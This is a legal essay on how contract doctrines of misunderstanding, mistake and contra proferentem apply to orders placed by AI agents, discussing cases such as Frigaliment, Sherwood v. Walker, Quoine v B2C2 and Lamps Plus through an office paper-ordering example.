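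The court held that there was never a contract, because price was a material term and each side had understood a different one. That result is debatable. If the president could see at a glance that $56 was too little, perhaps his employee had reason to know it too, in which case the company would have owed the full $5,620. But the employee had just been looking at $50 devices, so he had some excuse for hearing a similar price. The test is easy to state, but the whole sum can depend on a finding of fact on which sensible judges would differ.

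### What is chicken?

Judge Friendly opened his opinion in *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. International Sales Corp.* (1960) with "The issue is, what is chicken?" A Swiss company ordered frozen chicken in two sizes from a New York seller, and the larger birds were stewing chickens. The buyer said that "chicken" meant young birds for broiling and frying, while the seller said it meant any chicken of the right weight and quality. The opinion, which Open Casebook prints in full, shows how a court looks for the meaning of an ordinary word.

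Friendly started with the contract's text. The buyer pointed out that the smaller birds had to be young, since old ones do not come in that size, and argued that the larger ones must be young too. Friendly was not persuaded, because an order for apples in two sizes could be filled with two different kinds of apple. The words "Grade A, Government Inspected" gave the seller a better argument, that the contract had adopted the Department of Agriculture's definitions. Friendly returned to that argument later.

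Friendly next considered the dealings before the contract. The parties' cables were mostly in German but used the English word "chicken". The buyer said this was deliberate, because the German *Huhn* covers both broilers and stewing chickens. But the buyer had worked through a go-between, a Mr Stovicek, who was in New York for the Czechoslovak government at a trade fair. The seller's officer testified that he asked Stovicek what kind of chickens the buyer wanted, and that Stovicek answered "any kind of chickens". The officer also testified that he then asked whether the cable meant *Huhn*, and Stovicek said yes. Friendly would not let the buyer rely on its cable to Stovicek while rejecting what Stovicek said the cable meant.

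The buyer then argued from trade usage. Since the seller was new to the poultry business, the buyer had to show either that the seller knew of the usage or that practically everybody did. One of the buyer's witnesses said he would "definitely" take chicken to mean a broiler, but in his own business he wrote "broiler" when he wanted one. A witness for the seller said, "Chicken is everything except a goose, a duck, and a turkey." The government regulations listed six classes of chicken, including "Hen or stewing chicken or fowl".

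Market prices also supported the seller's reading. The buyer had offered 33 cents a pound for the larger birds when broilers of that weight cost between 35 and 37, and it could hardly have expected the seller to take a loss on purpose. Friendly gave no weight to the fact that the buyer complained after the first delivery but still let the second shipment go ahead.

All this showed that the seller's reading was honest and had outside support. Friendly dismissed the claim without deciding whether the buyer had sincerely meant broilers. As the plaintiff, the buyer had to prove that the contract used "chicken" in the narrower sense, and it had not done so.

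A court can use the burden of proof to decide a case when the evidence runs out, but this settles very little about what the disputed word meant. An appeals court in North Carolina was more demanding in *Joyner v. Adams* (1987), a dispute over a lease that required a developer to have some land developed by a certain date. The landowner thought this meant that construction of the buildings had to be at least ready to start, while the developer thought it meant that the lots had to be ready for building. The trial judge found that they had never agreed on the point but awarded the owner $93,695.75 because the developer had drafted the clause. The appeals court sent the case back because the judge had not first decided whether either of them knew, or had reason to know, what the other meant. The owner's claim would fail unless that finding favoured her.

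### Palmer's objections

Palmer found the 1964 draft of section 20 unsatisfactory. The American Law Institute kept the wording he criticized, so his objections apply equally to the final text.

One problem concerns slips of the pen. Suppose the owner of two tracts of land means to offer Blackacre but writes "Whiteacre", and the buyer accepts in good faith. Palmer says courts would undoubtedly hold the owner to a sale of Whiteacre. He explains this result by saying that the words had only one reasonable meaning and the buyer adopted it. But read literally, the section leaves them with no contract, because the owner did not know about his slip and so had no information from which to infer that the buyer was thinking of Whiteacre.

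Palmer also complains that the test ignores how ambiguous the words were and who chose them. In *United States Rubber Co. v. Silverstein* (1920), a father who had guaranteed one son's purchases wrote to the supplier about its bills and added, "I am good for what they buy." The supplier took "they" to include a second son, who had also gone into business. The father said he meant the first son and a daughter, who were partners. Palmer thinks one might well conclude that neither side had reason to know what the other meant, in which case section 20 would leave the supplier with nothing. New York's highest court nevertheless upheld a jury's verdict for the supplier. He argues that courts in such cases decide which meaning was more reasonable in the circumstances and then call the result "reason to know".

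The best answer to both points is that anyone who sends a message has reason to know that its reader will take the words in their ordinary sense. Section 202 of the Restatement gives words their generally prevailing meaning unless something indicates otherwise. The drafters seem to have read their own test this way. In one of their illustrations, a man writes an offer, decides not to send it and then posts it by mistake, and there is a contract unless the recipient knew or had reason to know of the error. Palmer agreed with that outcome but thought that "reason to know" could not produce it without losing its meaning. Palmer is right that, for plain words, the test is a roundabout way of saying that the plain meaning governs. But the objection goes too far, because the test still matters when the words have two ordinary senses, as "fifty-six twenty" has. The test can also take account of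 degrees of ambiguity, since *Joyner* treats reason to know as a question of fact, and how strongly the words pointed one way is evidence on that question.

Palmer's remaining objection is harder to answer. A man offers to sell his "horse" when he means his cow, and the buyer, who realises this, accepts. Under section 20 the buyer has bought the cow. Palmer supposes that the price was $600, the horse was worth $1,000 and the cow $300. The buyer tried to take advantage of a slip and deserves to lose the horse, but he must also pay twice what the cow is worth. Palmer would rather have judges enforce the sale of the cow only where the exchange is fair. In the rule's defence, the buyer could have avoided the loss by asking whether the seller meant the cow, but the size of that loss is unrelated to how badly he behaved.

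That objection has little force against an AI agent. Palmer worries about a buyer with his own money at stake, but an AI agent that knows the manager means cartons loses nothing by ordering cartons.

### From a bargain to an instruction

One idea that carries over fairly easily from these cases to AI agents is that fault in communicating can decide whose meaning counts. If the manager has ordered reams for a year and asks for "ten more of the usual" without hinting at a change, the failure is hers, and it would be odd to say that the AI agent misread her. If she gave a hint in something the AI agent had open, the failure is the AI agent's, even if anyone else would have taken her to mean reams.

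The other is that sometimes no reading is correct. When the manager has seen only cartons and the records show only reams, neither reading is better supported. She does have something in mind and could say what it was if asked, but asking can also fail. Chest of Books' *Effect Of Misunderstanding Of Offer And Acceptance Part 3*, from an old treatise, describes a man who offered a mare for $165. The buyer heard $65 and asked, "Did I understand you $65?" The seller misheard the question and thought the buyer had repeated his price correctly.

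The comparison is weaker for remedies. A court that finds no contract can leave the cotton with the seller and the money with the buyers. Even in *Konic*, where Spokane had installed the device, Konic could collect it. An AI agent has to choose before anyone knows there is a problem, and choosing to buy nothing may leave the office without paper. If the agent does buy paper, a later finding that neither meaning of the manager's instruction prevails does not cancel the separate contract with the supplier, which normally stands if the agent had authority to make it. There are also acts that no court can undo, such as sending an email that people have already read.

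The law treats this kind of misunderstanding as a failure of agreement, so an AI agent should try to notice it before acting. If the agent can't reach the manager, it can at least compare how easily she could reverse each error. If ten reams are too few, she can order more tomorrow, but unwanted cartons have to be returned.

An AI agent acting for the manager can also hardly claim the excuses open to a buyer or seller, since under agency law a representative should follow what he knows the principal means. The chicken seller was entitled to look after itself, and its honest reading of "chicken" happened to let it supply birds it had bought for 30 cents. Chest of Books describes another buyer, who wanted hemp and ended up with tow, a coarser fibre. He knew that the seller also had tow for sale but had not asked to see it, and the judge held that he had no duty to examine goods he did not want.

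It is also unclear what information an AI agent "has". A human clerk has what he has read and remembers, but an AI agent may have access to the manager's whole mailbox and calendar and open only the order history. If everything it can access counts, it had reason to know about any plan she ever wrote down, and it would have to read years of email before buying paper. If only the files it opened count, a provider could reduce its AI agent's responsibility by having it open fewer files. A workable standard is probably what a careful assistant would check before a purchase of that size. For $60 of paper, that might be the order history and this month's calendar, but a $50,000 order would justify much more reading.

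## Mistake: clear words that rest on a false belief

What an AI agent could have looked up also matters when the words are clear. If the manager orders ten cartons because she wrongly believes the stockroom is empty, everybody understands the order, so the problem is a mistake rather than a misunderstanding. Courts have separate rules for mistakes because the dispute is about whether one party can get out of the agreement, not what the parties agreed.

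American lawyers say "mutual mistake" when both parties hold the same false belief. Many English writers call that "common mistake" and use "mutual mistake" for parties who mean different things, such as the buyers and seller who had different ships called *Peerless* in mind. A search for "mutual mistake" in both countries' cases will therefore turn up two different subjects.

### When both sides share the belief

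Section 152 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts sets four conditions for cancelling a contract over a shared mistake. Both parties must have held the false belief when they made the contract. The belief must concern a basic assumption on which they made it, and the mistake must materially affect what they agreed to exchange. The party who wants to cancel must not bear the risk of the mistake. The contract is then voidable, which means that it stands unless the party hurt by the mistake cancels it.

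The best-known American example is *Sherwood v. Walker*, decided by the Michigan Supreme Court in 1887. A banker agreed to buy a cow, Rose 2d of Aberlone, for about $80 from the Walkers, cattle breeders who had told him she was probably barren. Before he could collect her, the Walkers discovered that she was pregnant, which made her worth at least $750, and they refused to hand her over. The banker won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court reversed and ordered a new trial, holding that the sellers could cancel if both sides had believed she could not breed. The majority reasoned that a barren cow was practically a different animal from a breeding one.

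Justice Sherwood, who had the same surname as the buyer, dissented. He thought the evidence showed that the buyer had hoped the cow would breed. If so, the two sides did not share the belief that she was barren. Only the sellers held it, and the buyer had bet, correctly, that they were wrong.

In 1982 the same court called the majority's opinion "inexact and confusing", limited it to its facts and adopted the Restatement's rules. The old approach distinguished a mistake about the nature of a thing from one about its value, but a mistake about whether a cow is pregnant could be argued to be either. The Restatement's approach depends more on who took the risk.

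Section 154 of the American Law Institute's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts* gives three grounds for placing the risk on a party. The parties may have agreed on it, as in an "as is" sale. A party may know that he has only limited knowledge of the facts but treat it as sufficient. Or a court may assign him the risk because that is reasonable in the circumstances. Page's *The Law Of Contracts*, an old treatise, puts the second ground in terms of what "mistake" means: someone who makes a contract knowing that he lacks an important fact cannot complain when the fact turns out badly. The Walkers might have lost under this rule, because they had said only that Rose was "probably" barren and sold her without finding out.

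In the stockroom example, the manager is mistaken if she counted the boxes on Friday and a colleague restocked the shelves over the weekend. If she hasn't looked for a month and supposes that the paper must have run out by now, she is knowingly guessing.

Under section 157, a person who carelessly failed to discover the facts can still cancel, unless the carelessness amounts to a failure to act in good faith and by reasonable standards of fair dealing. A manager who never thinks of checking is better placed than one who realises that she ought to check and orders anyway, because only the second has chosen to take a risk.

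### When only one side holds it

A contract is harder to cancel when only one party was mistaken, because the other may have relied on it innocently. Section 153 keeps the conditions about basic assumptions, material effect and risk, and adds another. Either enforcing the contract must be unconscionable, meaning so unfair that a court should refuse, or the other party must have had reason to know of the mistake or been at fault in causing it.

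Wrong prices are the usual example. In the California Supreme Court's *Donovan v. RRL Corp* (2001), a Lexus dealer told a local newspaper to replace a 1995 Jaguar in its advertisement with a 1994 model at $25,995. The newspaper changed the price but left the description of the 1995 car. Donovan, a customer, had seen other 1995 Jaguars for $8,000 to $10,000 more. He test-drove this one and offered the advertised price, and the salesperson immediately told him the price was a mistake. The sales manager apologised, offered to pay for his fuel and time, and then quoted $37,016 for the car, on which the dealer had already spent $35,000.

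The court held that the advertisement was an offer and that Donovan had accepted it, so there was a contract. But it let the dealer cancel, by four votes to two. The dealer had acted in good faith, did not bear the risk of the mistake, and would have had to sell for about $12,000 less than it intended. Because Donovan had not known of the mistake, the dealer needed to show that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, and the court agreed that it would be. Nobody at the dealership had checked a proof of the advertisement. A lower appeal court had called this negligent, but the dealer could still cancel.

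The case is a useful precedent for instructions that get garbled on the way, because the dealer's own instruction was correct and its go-between made the error. An AI agent could garble an order for paper in the same way. But the office would struggle to make the dealer's argument, since an unwanted $440 expense is far from unconscionable. The manager would instead have to show that the supplier had reason to know of the error. An order for ten cartons would hardly alert the supplier, but an order for 1,000 cartons from a customer who normally buys ten reams a month probably should.

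English law gives a mistaken party less help. As in the case of the oats, the other party must have known of the mistake, and the mistake must be about a term of the contract. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant per piece. The buyer could not hold them to it, because the earlier negotiations and trade practice made the slip obvious. In *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), a company settled its claim for a ship's delay after its employee got the date of unloading wrong by eleven days. The other side's employee noticed the error and kept quiet, but the settlement stood because the date was not one of its terms. An American court applying section 153 might well have let the company cancel the settlement.

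### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal relied on *Statoil* in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). As far as the judges knew, *Quoine* was the first case to apply the law of one-sided mistake to algorithmic trading. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it. Both used software that placed orders without anyone approving them.

On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and overlooked a necessary update to the program that placed most of the exchange's standing orders. The program could no longer get prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders to trade the cryptocurrencies Ethereum and Bitcoin. Over the next six days the old orders dwindled. With so few left, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed Ethereum might be unable to repay it, and it automatically bought Ethereum for them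 at the best price on offer.

That price came from B2C2. Its software normally calculated prices from other traders' orders. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote most of the software, had added a fallback price of ten Bitcoin for one Ethereum for times when there were too few orders. In thirteen trades, B2C2 sold the two customers about 309 Ethereum for about 3,092 Bitcoin. At the market rate of about 0.04 Bitcoin per Ethereum, they would have paid about 12 Bitcoin.

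Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. Its terms described a filled order as irreversible, so B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine had posted a notice on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the judges held that the notice had never become part of the contract. So Quoine had to rely on the law of mistake.

The judges quickly ruled out a shared mistake, because Boonen had deliberately programmed the price and so B2C2 was not mistaken about it. The harder argument was that the customers were mistaken and that B2C2 knew or should have known this. Under Singapore law, there is no contract if the other party actually knew of a mistake about a fundamental term. If it only should have known, a court can cancel the contract, provided that party also behaved unconscionably. These rules were hard to apply because the trades went through around midnight, when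 no human was watching.

Chief Justice Menon, writing for four of the five judges, considered the programmer's knowledge, because software that always gives the same output for the same input does only what its programmer has set it to do. The relevant period runs from the programming until the contract. A programmer who wrote the software innocently is therefore not protected if they later learn of an error and let the software keep running to profit from it. In this case the majority asked whether Boonen knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that.

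The answer was no. The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the software running and to protect his company if something unexpected happened. He had already lowered the fallback twice, from "a very high number" to 50 and then to 10, and he had not thought in any detail about how a trade at that price might happen. The majority also doubted that there was a relevant mistake. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but that was a belief about the circumstances, like the one about the unloading date in *Statoil*. Both sides' software had arrived at the price as its programmers intended.

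Jonathan Mance, a retired British judge, dissented. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Boonen himself had blamed a "Major Quoine database breakdown" in the subject line of an email at 6.15 the next morning. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not accept every absurd result. He did not think Quoine's carelessness should decide the case, because the same thing could have happened if a mouse had eaten a cable. He would have let Quoine cancel the trades, since nobody had suggested that reversing them would harm B2C2 or any outsider.

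The majority's best point is that these traders had chosen to trade without reviewing each deal, and that a court should not add that review afterwards. Software can also resell what it buys within seconds, and B2C2's had already sold almost a third of the Bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. But the majority's test is very hard to satisfy. Boonen could imagine a strange market in which a trader might really want to pay ten Bitcoin, and that was enough to defeat the claim of mistake, although no such market had ever occurred. It is also harder to prove that a programmer knew the other side would be mistaken if he gave little thought to what his software might do.

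### Software that nobody told what to do

In a passage Mance quoted, the trial judge expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could "be said to have a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on Singapore's rules, discusses this issue for systems that can give different outputs for the same input and run with no human in the loop.

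Varying outputs are only part of the difficulty. Even if a provider set up a language model to always give the same answer to the same request, nobody would have decided how it should respond to an order for paper. No engineer at the provider chose ten cartons in the way that Boonen chose the number ten.

If the supplier sold through an AI agent and a court looked at what the programmers knew, the supplier would almost never lose on this ground, because programmers who had never heard of the manager could hardly know that she was mistaken. The Singapore Court of Appeal knew of a similar danger, which two academics, Low and Mik, had pointed out: if only knowledge at the moment of the trade counted, everyone who traded by algorithm would be immune. The majority responded by looking back to the programming, but that does not help if nobody made a decision then about the kind of deal in dispute.

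The majority's approach also counts the knowledge of whoever is running the software, up to the moment of the contract, and that part should be kept. A supplier who notices that its AI agent is accepting absurd orders, and leaves it on to profit from them, is in the same position whichever kind of system it uses. Standing instructions matter too. If the supplier has told its AI agent never to query an unusually large order, someone has decided how to treat other people's errors, and a court can ask why.

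Mance's test works better where nobody knew or chose anything, because it does not depend on anyone's actual state of mind. A court would ask whether a reasonable person with the AI agent's information would have seen that something was wrong, which is close to the "reason to know" test for misunderstandings. It is also fair to expect more of a seller whose software can read a customer's order history than of one whose software can only process a list of prices. The test does risk hindsight bias, since many bad bargains look like obvious errors afterwards, and few cases are as easy as a price 250 times too high.

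*Agentic commerce*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, raises a more basic doubt about whether a deal still expresses the user's intention when an AI system uses its own judgement to set the terms. It quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intent to support a contractual promise. On that view, "buy whatever paper we need" might not bind the office, which would be hard on a supplier who had already delivered. An instruction to "order ten cartons" is precise enough to avoid this objection.

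### What the statutes add

Nearly every American state has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, whose section 10 covers some of these errors in messages between the parties. The Arizona Legislature's version is *44-7010. Effect of change or error*. The Act's official comment distinguishes a change, such as a buyer's computer turning her order for 100 widgets into 1,000, from an error, such as the buyer accidentally typing 1,000 and sending it.

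Section 10 has three main rules:

1. If the parties agreed to use a security procedure that would have caught the problem, and only one of them used it, that party can avoid the effect of the faulty message.
2. An individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's "electronic agent", the Act's term for automated software, can avoid the effect if the software gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must promptly tell the other side that she did not mean to be bound, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and have had no benefit from it.
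3. The parties' contract and the ordinary law, including the law of mistake, govern everything else.

The parties cannot contract out of the second or third rule. The second rule mainly encourages sellers to build in safeguards, since it does not apply when the seller shows the buyer a confirmation screen. On a supplier's website with no such screen, that rule would protect the manager if she typed "100" for "10", but not if her AI agent made the same slip, because it covers only errors by individuals. Under the comment, an error by the software is a system error, which falls under the other two rules.

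The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law went further in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under Article 8, if a party's automated system does something that party could not reasonably have expected, the other party cannot rely on the action if they knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that it was unexpected. According to the guide, the article is mainly about systems that do not follow fixed rules, although it also covers systems that do. The article does not cover a person's own typing errors, and the parties can agree to exclude it.

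Article 8 would have changed part of the argument in Singapore. Because it concerns what a party expected, the two customers would not have had to show that their mistake was about a term. They could have argued that nobody expects their software to buy at 250 times the market price. But they would still have had to show what B2C2 knew, or should have known, in the middle of the night. The drafters considered a rule on that point, which would have directed judges to the design of the system and the circumstances in which it was put into operation, but UNCITRAL records that they left the matter to the courts.

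Countries that adopt the model law can leave the article out. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the European Commission was considering several options, from integrating the model law to issuing recommendations and voluntary contract terms. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* describes a quicker route, a joint project with UNCITRAL to draft terms that businesses can put into their contracts.

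For the paper order, article 8 would help if the AI agent changed ten cartons to 1,000 and the supplier should have noticed. None of these rules helps with the stockroom, because the manager typed what she meant to type and the AI agent did what she expected.

### Forty reams in the stockroom

Suppose the inventory system, which the AI agent can open, shows 40 reams in stock. The manager needs 40 for her mailing and another ten for the month's ordinary printing. She hasn't added these up and thinks the shelves are empty, so she asks for ten cartons to be safe. She needs only one more carton, which costs $50.

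If she finds this out after delivery, contract law will not help her much. The supplier had no belief about her stockroom, so there was no shared mistake. A court would probably treat her belief that the shelves were empty as her own reason for buying, not as a basic assumption of the contract. Even if it didn't, enforcing a $450 purchase of spare paper would not be unconscionable, and the supplier had no reason to know what she had in stock. Her AI agent's access to the inventory might also count against her. When a representative deals with outsiders, agency law generally treats the principal as knowing what the representative knows about the business he is handling. If courts extend that rule to software, she could hardly claim she was mistaken about a figure her AI agent had read.

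She therefore needs to hear about the 40 reams before the order goes out. A supplier who knew about them could usually keep quiet, as the farmer did about his oats, but a representative could not. Section 8.11 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency requires him to make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that he knows, has reason to know or should know, if he has reason to know that she would want them or if they are material to his duties. The duty does not cover facts that he could not pass on without breaching a superior duty to somebody else. Stock levels are plainly material to buying paper, and the manager would expect anyone she sent to buy it to tell her about them.

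An AI agent that reads the instruction correctly, sees the 40 reams and buys ten cartons without telling the manager has therefore failed her. But cancelling the order would be no better. The AI agent would conclude from past orders that the 40 reams will last four months, because it doesn't know that the mailing will use them up. The office would then run out of paper, and nobody would know why. Cutting the order to one carton would be right, but the AI agent could choose that only by luck, because it depends on a fact that only the manager knows.

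The inventory record may also be wrong. Somebody may have taken the paper without recording it, and the manager may have been in the stockroom an hour ago. If so, she is right, and an AI agent that silently changed her order would be acting on a false belief of its own without giving her a chance to correct it.

A short message would deal with all of this: "The inventory system shows 40 reams, last updated on Monday. Do you still want ten cartons?" The first sentence matters most, because she would just say yes to the question alone. The date lets her judge how far to trust the figure, and she still makes the decision about the order.

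A representative has no duty to report every fact, and a manager would soon learn to ignore an AI agent that mentioned each small change in the price of paper. She can also narrow the duty herself, for example by saying that the stock records are unreliable and she doesn't want to hear about them. The hardest part to apply is "should know", which again raises the question of how much an AI agent ought to read before it acts. If the manager has given it the job of keeping the office supplied, along with access to the inventory, it should check the inventory before buying anything. If she has given it only a supplier's address and a payment card, it cannot know what is on the shelves, so the mistake is hers.

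## Contra proferentem: reading unclear words against their author

If the office's file holds six orders for reams and six for cartons, a court can hear all the evidence and still not know what "ten of the usual" meant. It could hold that there was no contract, as in the case of the two ships called *Peerless*, but that is awkward once somebody has used the goods. Lawyers have an old tie-breaker for such cases, *contra proferentem*, which means "against the one who puts forward" the words. At first sight, this rule disadvantages anyone who uses an AI agent, because the user normally writes the instruction.

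### A rule of last resort

Section 206 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Contracts applies when a court has to choose among the reasonable meanings of a promise, an agreement or a term. The court generally prefers the meaning that is worse for "the party who supplies the words", or for whoever else the document came from. Since the meaning must be reasonable, nobody could use the rule to read the paper order as an order for ten sheets.

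Courts are supposed to apply this rule last. Trans-Lex's *Interpretation against the party that supplied the term* (2016), from a University of Cologne collection of international commercial law, applies it only if doubts remain after ordinary interpretation. Its commentary adds an exception for an ambiguity that the parties discussed when they made the contract. In *Joyner v. Adams*, the dispute over developing land, the trial judge had ruled against the developer for having drafted the clause. The appeals court called this a mistake in its opinion, reprinted by Open Casebook. Writing down a clause that both sides have settled does not make someone its author. Both sides knew the property business and had negotiated the clause closely, and nothing showed that the developer, rather than the landowner, had chosen the wording.

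The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lamps Plus, Inc. v. Varela* (2019) explains what kind of rule contra proferentem is. A hacker tricked an employee of Lamps Plus, a lighting retailer, into disclosing the tax information of about 1,300 colleagues. One of them, Frank Varela, sued the company on behalf of the group. He had signed an agreement to take disputes to arbitration, a private alternative to court, but the agreement was unclear about whether it allowed group arbitration. A federal appeals court read the unclear wording against the company, which had written the agreement.

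The Supreme Court reversed, five to four. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that *contra proferentem* applies only after a court has found that it cannot tell what the parties intended, and then settles the matter on grounds of public policy. He noted that the Restatement lists section 206 under "Considerations of Fairness and the Public Interest", apart from its rules on the meaning of agreements. He reasoned that federal law requires real consent to group arbitration, which a rule of policy could not supply. Justice Kagan, dissenting, thought that the agreement plainly allowed group arbitration, and she defended the rule as treating all contracts alike.

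The result depended on the arbitration statute, but Roberts's description of the rule is standard, and the court in *Joyner* had described it in much the same way in 1987. Suppose a court reads "ten of the usual" as cartons only because the manager wrote the words. The court has not found that she meant cartons, or even that a reasonable recipient would have thought so. Its judgment would therefore not be evidence that an AI agent that bought cartons had understood her, and a developer who used it as a model answer for training or testing would be wrongly treating it as such evidence.

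### Insurance and standard forms

American courts also developed a much harsher version, which *Flipping the Script* (Horton, 2009) traces to fire insurance. In *First National Bank v. Hartford Fire Insurance Co.* (1877), the Supreme Court admitted that the insurer's reading fitted the literal words best, but ruled against the insurer because the clause was ambiguous and the insurer's people had written it. Ambiguity had become the first and only thing the court considered. Horton calls this "strict liability" because the author loses even if it could not have written the clause more clearly.

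The rule can have startling effects. A truck rental company in Minnesota owned 67 vehicles and had a policy with a limit of $25,000 per vehicle. The state's supreme court held that the company had $1,675,000 of cover for a single accident.

Courts extended the strict version to mortgages, leases and product warranties, and one applied it in favour of the Coca-Cola Bottling Company. Later they mostly confined it to "contracts of adhesion", meaning standard forms that the customer must take or leave. Leib and Thel (2015), in *Contra Proferentem and the Role of the Jury in Contract Interpretation*, list modern cases outside insurance in which courts have used some form of the rule against employers, landlords, a bank and a lawyer who had written a letter to another lawyer. They also find confusion about whether the judge or the jury should apply it. In California, jurors use it only if they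 are otherwise deadlocked.

Horton reports that the strict version is in decline, partly because of class actions, in which many customers sue together. Buyers of nearly half a million Ford trucks complained that the "upgraded radiator" in their sales papers was the standard one. Ford argued that its own phrase was ambiguous, rather than defending a different meaning. A court would therefore need separate evidence of what each buyer had understood, it said, so the buyers could not sue as a group. Under the strict version, this argument would fail because the ambiguity alone would decide the case against Ford. But many courts have accepted it from companies that wrote unclear forms.

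### Three reasons for the rule

The oldest reason for the rule is that the author could have removed the doubt more easily than anyone else. The manager only had to add the word "reams". If one order in a hundred went wrong and cost her $440, adding that word would save her $4.40 an order on average, which easily justifies the effort of typing it. But she has to think of it, and after a year of buying reams she may see only one meaning in "the usual", while the AI agent has the supplier's catalogue open and can see both pack sizes. Richard Posner, the judge in the envelope case, thinks the author is probably better placed to avoid an ambiguity, but adds in a passage quoted by Leib and Thel that "this is not always the case".

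Horton doubts that the threat works well even on companies with lawyers. On his account, a company will rewrite a clause if

C < P₁(X + P₂Y),

where C is the cost of the revision, P₁ the chance of a lawsuit, X the cost of fighting it, P₂ the chance of losing and Y the amount at stake. Suppose that an insurer could rewrite a clause for $10,000. It faces a 5% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $60,000 to fight, with an even chance of losing $400,000. The right-hand side comes to $13,000, so the revision seems worthwhile. But that assumes the new wording leaves no other reasonable reading. Under the strict version, a clause that is clearer but still imperfect loses just as the old one did. Horton notes that insurers often keep confusing clauses and raise their premiums instead.

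Another reason is that authors are sometimes vague on purpose. A mobile phone company in Alabama promised to bill "per minute" but rounded up every fraction of a minute. When customers sued as a group, the company argued that its own contract was ambiguous, and won. This reason has some force against users whose instructions involve a gamble. Someone who tells an AI agent to "buy a few more shares if the price dips" can keep the shares if they go up and complain of a misreading if they go down. An office manager, by contrast, gains nothing by confusing her own AI agent about paper.

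The third reason is unequal bargaining power, which Roberts said in *Lamps Plus* was the rule's main basis. Justice Ginsburg's dissent described employees who must accept arbitration on their employer's terms or give up their jobs. Power cannot be the whole explanation, though, because some courts, including New York's, let very large companies use the rule against their insurers. Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, explores the opposite approach, filling gaps in favour of the stronger party. Some missing terms, such as the price, only divide the gains from a deal, and the stronger party would have bargained for the larger share. That argument concerns terms nobody wrote, so it does not contradict section 206, but it suggests that sympathy for the weaker party is a poor guide to what the two would have agreed.

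### Making the better-informed party speak

Economists have offered a more ingenious defence. A default rule is a term the law supplies when a contract does not cover a point. Most defaults copy what most people would have wanted, so that the parties can leave the point out. Others are deliberately unwelcome, to push the parties to settle the point themselves. An encyclopedia abstract on FindLaw calls these "information-forcing" or "penalty" defaults. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the idea in 1989 and, as Horton recounts, gave *contra proferentem* as an example in a footnote. A party that knows more than the other, and will suffer if it leaves a point unclear, has a reason to spell the point out.

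One of their main examples resembles the paper order. Under American sales law, courts will not enforce an order for goods that gives no quantity, because the parties can agree on a number beforehand much more cheaply than a court can determine one later. By the same reasoning, the truck rental judgment might be worthwhile despite its odd result, because it would lead other insurers to write clearer limits.

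The law professor Eric Posner, however, argues that none of the proposed examples is clearly a penalty default. The economist Eric Maskin argues that the parties have equally strong reasons to share information without a penalty default. Horton also objects that the strict version of the rule punishes the author even when other evidence would easily have shown what the parties meant, so there was little to gain by forcing the author to disclose it.

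In the paper order, only the manager knows about the mailing, and if she had to pay for every unclear order, she would have a reason to mention it. But only the provider knows how its AI agent chooses between reams and cartons when the records conflict, and how many other customers have complained. Making the manager pay gives the provider no reason to reveal any of that.

A penalty also works only on someone who realises that something needs clarifying. The manager sends one order and thinks it is clear, but a provider that has handled thousands of similar orders will have seen which phrases cause trouble. The threat of having to pay is therefore more likely to change what the provider does.

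### Two permitted voyages

Judges read principals' instructions this way more than two hundred years ago. In *Manella, Pujals & Co. v. Barry* (1806), which Horton describes, a Spanish firm told an American merchant to ship tobacco to Europe and to "seek captains of fidelity, American born". The merchant used foreign ships, which were captured. He argued that the 3,000 miles between him and his principals justified reading their words against them. Chief Justice Marshall agreed and held that the instructions required only neutral ships.

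*Kingston v. Kincaid et al*, a Circuit Court, D. Pennsylvania case from the same year, shows the limits of that protection. Stephen Kingston, a Philadelphia merchant, had sent two ships to the West Indies in 1799 in the care of his brother Henry. Henry sent one, the *Eliza*, on to the defendants in Jamaica, with letters telling them to send it to Honduras to load logwood and mahogany. In a letter of 10 October he added that his brother would no doubt prefer a good paying cargo straight back to Philadelphia, if they could find one. The defendants sent the ship to New York with a cargo consigned to other people.

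Justice Bushrod Washington told the jury that a court must read ambiguous orders most strongly against the person "who has been guilty of the ambiguity". The defendants still lost, because even on the reading most favorable to them, the letters allowed only Honduras or Philadelphia. The defendants argued that the ship and her captain were unfit for the Honduras voyage, that the price of dyewood had fallen, and that it was too late in the season for Philadelphia. Washington replied that if it was too late for Philadelphia, that was a conclusive reason to choose Honduras. It was up to the owner to judge whether the Honduras voyage was worth making. The defendants had also loaded some sugar for Kingston's account, which sold at a loss. No one had ordered or forbidden this, and Washington said the defendants must bear the loss.

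A provider that relied on this rule would face the same limit. If the records support both reams and cartons, it could argue that the manager's vagueness left its AI agent free to buy either. It could not defend buying another brand that the AI agent considered better value, because no reasonable reading of "the usual paper" includes another brand. Agency law similarly protects a representative who reads ambiguous orders reasonably. But the provider's argument is also weaker than the merchant's in *Manella*, because the merchant was an ocean away from his principals, while the manager can usually answer a message within minutes.

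### Who wrote the words?

The letters in the ship cases came from one side, but an AI agent often acts on text by several authors. Suppose the manager types "Order ten more of the usual paper". Her employer has written a standing instruction, "Buy in bulk where sensible". The provider has designed the box she types into and written terms of service that make the customer responsible for "orders placed on your instructions".

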